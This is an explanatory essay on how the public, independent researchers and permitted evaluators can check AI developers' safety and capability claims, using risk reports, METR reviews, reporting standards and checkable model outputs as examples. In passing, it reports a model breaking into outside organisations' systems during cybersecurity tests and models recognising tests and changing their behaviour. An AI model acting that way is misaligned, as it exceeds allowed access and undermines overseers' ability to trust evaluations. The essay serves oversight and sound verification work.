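# Who can check claims about AI safety and capability: the public or specialists only

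## What it means to check a claim about an AI system

Companies that build AI systems regularly state, for example, that a model cannot help an amateur make a weapon, that it solves most of a set of programming problems, or that staff monitor what it does inside the company. Such a statement is an *assurance claim* when someone offers it as a reason for confidence that an AI system or its developer has a certain safety property, capability or practice. Customers, governments and ordinary users act on these claims, but few of them see the evidence behind them. Checking a claim means comparing it with that evidence, or with new evidence, to find out how likely it is to be true.

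Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made one such claim in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, 2026. A risk report is a document in which a developer estimates how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm and gives its reasons. Anthropic rated the risk from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as low, one step up from the "very low" of its previous report. Misalignment means that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend.

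Anthropic bases its "low" rating on eight claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about will do little harm on average, that severe and pervasive misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent several of the remaining dangers. The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on four more, which concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the particular way it trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment tests. Checking the rating means checking these claims, which require very different material.

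### Three people with the same claim in front of them

Members of the public can read the 186-page report, and several have. The day after publication, a blog post on computer security, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), compared the new ratings with the old ones. It highlighted Anthropic's admission that one of its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. It also noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models now score so close to the top of its best tests that the results are no longer very informative. On the forum LessWrong, another reader reconstructed the misalignment argument step by step in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Readers like these can find a flaw in the reasoning, a change since the last edition or a conflict with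 another document, but they cannot find out whether Anthropic's staff ran the tests as described or whether a bad result is missing.

If a developer sells access to a model, an independent researcher can send it tasks and record its responses. Researchers often use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that let people compare models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has estimated "time horizons" for many Claude models, meaning the length of software task each can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) counted those estimates as public evidence. Such results provide only limited evidence on the claim about concealed abilities, because a model that hides an ability from Anthropic may hide it from the researcher too. Anthropic also lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise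 tests more often than it believes.

The researcher also lacks access to the systems that the claims describe. The rating covers "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic had not released, so no outsider could send it prompts. The claims about safeguards concern monitoring software and logs inside the company.

The remaining role is the *evaluator*, an outside person or body that tests a model or examines a developer's evidence with the developer's permission. METR has often done this too. For a review in October 2025, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For the next review, in March 2026, Anthropic showed METR five passages it had cut from the public text and answered more than two dozen questions.

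METR also examined the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion ordinary readers could not have reached. Yet they describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could read more of Anthropic's account of its tests than the public could, but they did not examine the underlying records.

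### What a check needs, and whose permission

People checking a claim about an AI system need *artifacts*, and some lack them: model weights, test questions, transcripts, code, internal data and records. Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and study its internals without asking its developer.

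*Public verification* is checking a claim with material open to everyone, so the checker needs no one's permission. *Specialist verification* is checking a claim with restricted artifacts, by people to whom the developer or a government has given access. The distinction depends on permission rather than expertise, so a machine learning professor who probes a commercial model from a university office is doing public verification, even if few people could follow the work. METR does both, sometimes within one review. Its reviews of October 2025 and March 2026 present the non-public evidence under a separate heading.

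To check a claim about an AI system, an evaluator needs the right artifact. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR quotes a warning that ARC could not yet reliably judge the risky capabilities of GPT-4 as launched. To do that, ARC would have to experiment on the final version and do its own fine-tuning, which is extra training that can bring out abilities a model does not normally show. Fine-tuning requires either the model's weights or a developer willing to run the training for the evaluator.

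### Published, checkable, checked

People often conflate three things when they treat transparency as sufficient. *Disclosure* means that someone has published something. *Verifiability* means that the available material is enough to check the claim. *Actual checking* means that someone has done the work. Any of these can be missing while another is present.

Discussions of verifiability usually start from a definition by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They define a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough to be false, for which people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it is to be true. They do not require mathematical proof, and they expect the attainable certainty to vary from claim to claim. They also suggest that vagueness may be the most serious obstacle, because developers' claims are often too loose for anyone to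 assess with the little information that is public.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated R&D, meaning AI systems doing research and development themselves. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, even though the reviewers had also seen material that Anthropic kept private. The risk may well have been very low, but a reader could not learn that from the report.

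The evidence needed to check a claim can also exist without anyone checking it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the real internet, and announced that Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems on three occasions. The search had missed a batch. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling files to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The evidence had existed for about seven months. Nobody outside Anthropic could have known that the July count was incomplete. Staff already had all the access they needed, but they discovered the error because they were preparing for an outside group to examine the files.

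Some checks rely on evidence the public never sees. In November 2026 METR published a much deeper inquiry, for which it had the private version of the August risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Before publication, Anthropic removed a good deal of METR's accompanying analysis of how fast its AI development was moving. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others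 to speed up.

### Degrees of "public"

Material open to everyone is still more useful to some people than to others, so it helps to distinguish three degrees of "public."

Any reader can work with documents such as risk reports and the *system cards* that developers publish with new models to describe how they tested them and what they found. When Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, compared it with an estimate METR had made a few days earlier that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argued that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently say that its models remained below its own threshold for automated research. Anyone with both documents can test that argument in an afternoon, but they cannot reproduce the 1.9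 estimate, because METR derived it from data that Anthropic does not publish. Much public checking similarly depends on a step that only people with access can repeat.

Other checks require programming skill and a modest budget for ordinary access to a model or a few rented processors. Examples include rerunning a published benchmark and looking for behaviour that a system card omits. Only a small share of the public can do this, but that is still many thousands of people, and the developer does not choose them.

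Some checks need the computing resources of a large company. After the fourth break-in came to light, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Even if Anthropic had published the whole collection, a person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 years of full-time work. In practice, only someone able to run a capable model millions of times could repeat the search, and everyone else would have to trust that person's findings. Brundage and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, when they asked how academics could study large AI systems impartially without industry's computing power.

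### From ten proposals to evaluators on site

The report by Brundage and colleagues grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Many AI companies were adopting ethics principles at the time, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. Brundage and colleagues compared AI with air travel, where people trust aircraft because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround them, and far less because of manufacturers' publicity about safety. They wanted something similar for AI, and feared that without it people would swing between blind trust and blind rejection.

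*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposes ten mechanisms to help people check AI developers' claims. Four are institutional: third-party auditing, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), bounties for people who report bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about AI incidents. Three concern software: audit trails that record how a developer built and used a system, research into interpretability (what goes on inside a model), and machine learning methods that protect privacy. The three hardware mechanisms are secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for academics' computing power.

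Of the measures listed, bounties and academic computing let more of the public check a claim, but an outside auditor can usually check only what the developer allows. Brundage and colleagues also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

Audits by outsiders whom developers let in have since expanded. METR described its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and called for formal arrangements with guaranteed access. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all taking part in a single exercise on the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal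 systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Critics object that developers still choose who reviews them.

Those six people can see much that readers of the *Risk Report* cannot. Anthropic (2025) said it had cut text from the first of these reports if it would make misuse easier, or if it was commercially sensitive and publishing it would not benefit the public enough. People still disagree about how much a developer should publish despite such concerns. The question for people outside the company is which claims they can check themselves, and what is lost when they cannot.

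## Wording a claim so that others can check it

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and used a six-field rubric to assess whether a reader could validate each one from the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of how the developer ran the test, and no access to the context of the evaluation. Ambiguous wording is easy to fix, and a fuller description of the test may take a page or two. Missing context is harder to fix because the developer may have to release more material or give outsiders access. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to address these problems.

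Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* was broader, covering 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards (short documents describing a model) on the sharing platform Hugging Face, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. On a three-point scale, Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims scored worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The gap between Mahule's 38.1% and the other audit's 21% means little, because the two audits covered different documents and questions.

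Chaudhury calls the smaller audit a proof of concept, and it cannot show much about the industry as a whole. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, sampling error alone would leave the true share between about 13% and 33%. The audit also doesn't show that the other claims are false, since a claim can be true and still impossible to check.

A different rubric might also have given a different number. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) used its own five-field schema and acknowledges in its conclusion that this may not be the right one. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) used a scoring rubric from 1 to 5 but defined only 1 and 5, so the scores in between reflect the judgement of the two authors who assigned them.

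Even counting claims can be difficult, because they are not always written as sentences. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) concerns claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper version of another, performs as well as the original. Six model cards from one publisher had the same kind of evidence behind them, but three made the claim in a sentence, two showed two scores side by side, and one made it only in a table cell. An auditor who counts sentences would find three claims, while readers may well take away six.

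### Four forms of claim

The evidence a claim needs depends largely on its logical form. Most assurance claims take one of four forms, or combine several.

One genuine example is enough to establish that a model *can* do X. If a developer claims that its model can find unknown flaws in a widely used program, it can point to one, and any competent programmer can confirm that the flaw exists. The main difficulty is showing that the example is genuine. The model must have done the work itself, without a person steering it to the answer or a solution in its training data, and the example must really be an example of X. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends asking what exactly the claim is, what the developer tested, and why the test supports the claim. The last question is often harder to answer when X is abstract,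 because a test can measure arithmetic accuracy directly but not intelligence. The guide warns against using International Mathematical Olympiad questions to infer a much broader ability that would also require common sense and adaptability.

A claim that a model does X at a certain rate needs a sample, and readers have to know where the sample came from, how many times the model tried and what counted as success. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) deals with recipes for fine-tuning, which people often rerun on new data. Many model cards describe the recipe down to the random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices) but leave out how often it fails. The paper proposes counting failures against a stated bar, putting an upper bound on the probability of failure, and writing "not established" when there are too few runs to support the claim. Someone with the same data can then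 rerun the recipe and check the failure rate. They still cannot confirm that the developer counted every past run, and a developer that leaves out bad runs without disclosing it can report almost any rate it likes.

A claim that a model *will not* do X covers an endless number of situations, so one counterexample refutes it but no finite set of tests can prove it. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, that rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that receives a million similar requests a day would still fail about 3,000 times a day. The risk in real use is higher, because attackers choose their requests carefully and models may behave differently when tested. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International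 AI Safety Report for the finding that models now tell tests apart from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

"The model cannot do X" has the same form, since it rules out every prompt, tool and extra round of training that might get it to do X. This is partly why Anthropic's claim about hidden abilities is so hard to check. A developer can avoid this problem by making a narrower claim that a finite test can settle, such as "The model refused all 400 requests on this list."

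Finally, a developer may claim that it followed a procedure, for example that staff tested the final version of a model or reviewed every alert. Checking such a claim takes records such as logs, dated files and minutes of meetings, which nobody can get by sending prompts to the model. Anthropic's July 2026 count of break-ins could only be checked with records of this kind, because Anthropic assumed that its search had covered every relevant transcript. To make such checks possible, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors of developers' practices to have access to non-public information.

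Many of the claims that matter most assert that a model is "safe enough" or its dangers "adequately mitigated". Vishwarupe and colleagues call such claims normative, in contrast to descriptive claims such as a benchmark score. To check a normative claim, a reader needs the evidence and must also know how much risk the developer considers acceptable, and why. One of their examples is a report that an outside team found no "uplift" above a threshold, meaning that the model did not give a would-be weapon maker more than a certain amount of help. They say that developers almost never publish the protocol behind such a statement or their reasons for choosing the threshold. They object that the more a safety claim matters, the less anyone can reproduce it. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra likewise considers current safety claims too imprecise to verify.

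### Rewriting a vague claim

The claim "our model reliably refuses dangerous biology requests" can be read in two ways, and neither can be checked yet. "Reliably" suggests a rate, since it allows for occasional failures, but many readers will understand it to mean that the model never helps with such requests.

The words "our model" need replacing first, because a developer may offer several versions under one name. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has set up a working group on biological evaluations with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The group's work programme treats a test result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure. The system includes the underlying model and any standing instructions, settings, tools and safeguards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) requires much less detail. It flags a result as hard to reproduce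 if the record omits either the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, or the maximum length of the output.

A claim about a model should include a sentence on its safeguards. A refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter that blocks the request, and customers who get the model without the filter are using a different system. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends that developers report on each major way they offer a model, instead of once per model. These details can be brief. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio stated that it had tested two pre-release versions between April 2 and April 9, 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. Readers can therefore tell that the high scores describe the model without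 that filter.

A developer that makes a claim about "dangerous biology requests" has to define them as a particular set of prompts. It may have good reason to keep the prompts secret, since they could help an attacker, and *Issue Brief*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, puts private datasets in its most restricted tier. But the developer can still publish how many prompts there were, who wrote them and what subjects they covered, along with one example with the dangerous details blacked out. As GovAI recommends, it should also report how the model handles harmless questions, because a model that refuses every question containing the word "virus" could otherwise get a perfect score.

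The number of attempts matters because models do not answer the same way every time. Suppose a model refuses a request nine times out of ten. A tester who asks once will probably see a refusal, but a user who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting an answer, if the attempts are independent. Readers also need to know whether the testers tried *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round safeguards.

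"Refuses" can be hard to apply when grading responses, because a model may decline and then add some useful background, or appear to comply while giving an answer that would not work. The developer needs a rule for such cases, and readers need to know who applied it and how often the graders agreed.

That leaves the error margin and the result that would prove the claim wrong. The developer should choose the latter before it sees any results, and lodge it with someone outside the company, so that nobody can move the bar afterwards. With invented numbers, the claim might now read:

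> From March 2 to March 6, 2026, we tested version 3.1 of our model as we sell it to businesses, at its default settings, with its safety training and content filters active. We sent it 400 requests for help with making or spreading dangerous pathogens, five times each, without attempting jailbreaks. Three microbiologists wrote the requests. Two others graded all 2,000 responses and agreed on 97% of them; a third decided the rest. A response counted as a refusal only if it contained nothing that would help someone carry out the request. The model refused 98.6% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.6% to 99.6%). It also refused 4% of 400 harmless biology questions. Before testing, we told an outside evaluator that a refusal rate below 95%, on these requests or on a new set written to the same description, would refute our claim.

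The new wording is much longer than the original and claims less. It covers only plain requests, so a developer that wants credit for resisting jailbreaks must run another test. One harmful answer would refute "our model never helps" but not this version. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators for enough context to let readers judge how far a result applies elsewhere. The new wording gives readers that context, and they can also decide whether 98.6% counts as "reliably".

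Readers must still take part of the claim on trust. The public cannot see the 400 requests, and only someone with the company's records could rule out that staff ran the test three times and reported the best result. But readers can see exactly what information is missing and ask for it.

### STREAM and how well developers meet it

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned this sort of list into a reporting standard. It applies to benchmarks that developers use to find out whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The group took advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria under six headings:

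| Heading | Criteria | Example of what a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there were, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version staff tested, with which safeguards, and how hard they tried to bring out its full ability |
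| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, error margins and number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What results would have changed the conclusion |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing.

McCaslin and colleagues supply sample wording for each criterion. In one example, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A score above 60% would be only weak evidence that it has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. In another example, the developer gives the British and American government testing bodies a list of five conditions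 before it runs its tests, and states that meeting any three would put the model in a higher risk category.

STREAM scores only how well a developer reports its tests. A developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test if it described the test well enough for readers to see the flaws, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM also counts only what appears in the report, so a developer gets no credit for human baselines that readers would have to look up in another paper.

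In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently. All three researchers then settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in their tally at least partly, and 8 of those fully. This count overstates how well each report did, because it combines the best parts of all three. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, the best in the o3 report 11 of 20, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

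No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. The missing elicitation details are a particular problem for claims that a model *cannot* do something. Reed and colleagues quote OpenAI's caution that evaluations give a "lower bound" on what a model can do. Without those details, readers cannot judge how far above that bound the model's real ability might be.

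Small omissions can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, which suggests no progress. It had used a format with one correct answer per question. The test's designers at SecureBio recommend a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct answer. In their own tests with that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used, but the designers published their recommendation only later, and few readers could have guessed how much the choice mattered. In the Gemini report, Google compared its model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others.

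The three companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the scores are a baseline and cannot be used to judge whether the standard has changed anything. The companies were also among the most open at the time; some rivals had published too little to score. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. However, Vishwarupe and colleagues note that on a broader measure of disclosure, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers averaged 40 out of 100 and the leading ones scored lower than the year before. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly reach top scores on biology benchmarks whose methods are public, while the methods behind most other biology tests are often very opaque.

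Some of that opacity is deliberate, since a detailed account of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Under STREAM, a developer may leave out hazardous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a stricter rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Authors would list every safety claim, its scope and the artifacts needed to check it. If they could not show those artifacts to anyone, even in confidence, they would have to reword the claim accordingly. They could still describe the test as background, but not use it to argue that a model was "below threshold" or that its dangers were adequately mitigated.

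## Checking what a model has produced, without access to the model

A developer that cannot show its tests can sometimes publish something the model produced. Some results are hard to find but easy to check, and checking them requires neither access to the model nor the developer's permission.

Factoring is a simple example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Someone looking for the two prime numbers that multiply to 6,887 could try the primes in order (2, 3, 5 and so on), and would fail 19 times before finding that 71 divides it exactly, giving 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication, 71 × 97 = 6,887. The difference becomes enormous with longer numbers. A laptop can multiply two 130-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody publicly factored one famous product of two such primes until September 2026.

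RSA-260 is a product of two primes and has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits (binary digits). Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, describes the RSA numbers as challenge problems for gauging the security of RSA encryption, which depends on factoring being hard. The previous record, from February 2020, was 829 bits. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 on September 3 with the company's coding agent, Devin. The next day Gudipati (2026) posted the larger factor in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, so anyone can divide RSA-260 by it and check that there is no remainder. On September 19 Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 using Claude, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

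The challenge numbers had been public for more than twenty years, so nobody could have cheated by multiplying two large primes and then claiming to have factored the result.

But the factors are much weaker evidence about AI, because they would be the same if Lu had found them without Devin. According to PostQuantum.com, the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines, so the records also depended on a known method and a lot of hardware. Readers can check that the factors are correct, but they have to take on trust how the work was divided between Lu and the agents.

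### A counterexample that fits on three lines

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together have different outputs, so the map can be undone locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone globally, meaning that no two points share an output, however far apart they are.

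In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that this was false, in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls a very casual post on X. Alpöge had found a counterexample using the model Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao explains it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. With the variables renamed, the map turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

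> (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
>
> y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
>
> 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer algebra program can confirm in moments. The rest of the check takes only fractions. If x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, almost every term vanishes and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Then xy is −3/2, and both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. The first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Two different inputs have given the same output, so nobody can recover the input from it, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. (It remains open in two.)

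Finding the map was harder than checking it. Tao points out that more than a thousand terms of the determinant had to cancel, while a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search was therefore very unlikely to succeed. The model also could not have copied the answer from a textbook, because mathematicians had been looking for such a map for decades.

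Others quickly confirmed the result. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code that verify the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it in Isabelle, a program for verifying proofs, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. They also record that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. No calculation can confirm these credits, or show how many failed maps came first or how many hints the mathematicians gave.

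### What a Lean check covers

Most mathematical results need long arguments, and few people can follow those at the frontier of a field. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, automates much of the checking. A person or an AI system writes the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from what came before.

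de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, stresses that the kernel is small and that people can export proofs and check them independently. Readers therefore need to trust a modest amount of code and can ignore the reputation of whoever wrote the proof. De Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of Alexeev and Mixon, who solved a $1,000 prize problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. If ChatGPT had made a false step, the kernel would have rejected it.

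noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains why a person still has to do some reading when Lean checks a proof. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will then accept everything that depends on it. Some commands hand part of the checking to a compiler, which adds to the code that readers must trust. An author can also declare extra axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. A simple search finds most of these shortcuts, and the main files for the ten results that noze examined contained none of them.

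It is harder to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the headline. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and any subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. In a research problem, a chain of technical definitions may hide a mismatch like this. The kernel will still accept the proof, because it proves the statement in the file.

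This translation needs particular care when a model does it. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and looks for a proof. A separate checker verifies every step of the proof, but someone who understands the original problem still has to compare it with the translation.

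Outsiders can check a model's output only if the developer releases it. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a new formula in theoretical physics, which GPT-5.2 Pro had conjectured and an internal model had proved. Physicists could test the formula, and the researchers involved had checked it by hand. But users of Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for Lean users, could not work out what OpenAI meant by a "formal proof" or which language it was in.

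### Success rates, costs and credit

A correct result is not evidence of how often the model succeeds. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers have checkable proof code, according to *and the proof is checked in Lean*, a post on the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. People have to check the remaining 400 or so by reading them.

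Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. This is an impressive rate for research problems, but it depends on how many problems OpenAI tried, which outsiders cannot check. If OpenAI had tried 40,000, the 722 manuscripts could be the same and the rate would be under 1%. The rate also combines full solutions with partial progress, although readers can separate those by going through the manuscripts.

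Cost figures can also be accurate but misleading. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost under $50. The paper adds that this price makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings. A reader who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate the cost of finding such a flaw.

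The same model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme in a US government standards process. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the public code can generate fresh keys for HAWK-256, the smallest version, and test the attack on them, so a sceptic can use a key that Anthropic has never seen. Anthropic estimates that the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack remains impractical against the two larger versions, so nobody can confirm the new estimates for them by running it, and experts have to examine the reasoning.

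Outsiders cannot confirm Anthropic's account of how the model did it from the code. Anthropic says the work took about 60 hours. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the company also says that each of two cryptographic attacks cost roughly $100,000 and that the human researchers mostly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and verified the results. Outsiders would need the prompts and billing records to check these claims.

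Records matter even more when people disagree about credit. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

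Lean cannot settle this dispute, because the proof is correct whoever had the idea. An investigator would need OpenAI's logs of Buckmaster's prompts, a record of what data went into the model and when, and the instructions that staff gave the agents. Staff messages might matter too, since a researcher can pass on an idea heard in conversation. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own, heavily AI-assisted proof for the case with no outside force. That proof shows that they were working seriously on the problem, but not what OpenAI knew about their work in September.

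### Software flaws found by a restricted model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know what role humans had played. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that he was taking Anthropic's word for it because the company had publicly demonstrated numerous bugs and secured the cooperation of the biggest technology and security firms, and because a bluff would quickly backfire.

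Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) compiled the public evidence. It treats finding a flaw in a program as a separate skill from *exploiting* it, which means using the flaw to make the program do something unauthorised. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they had looked at tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

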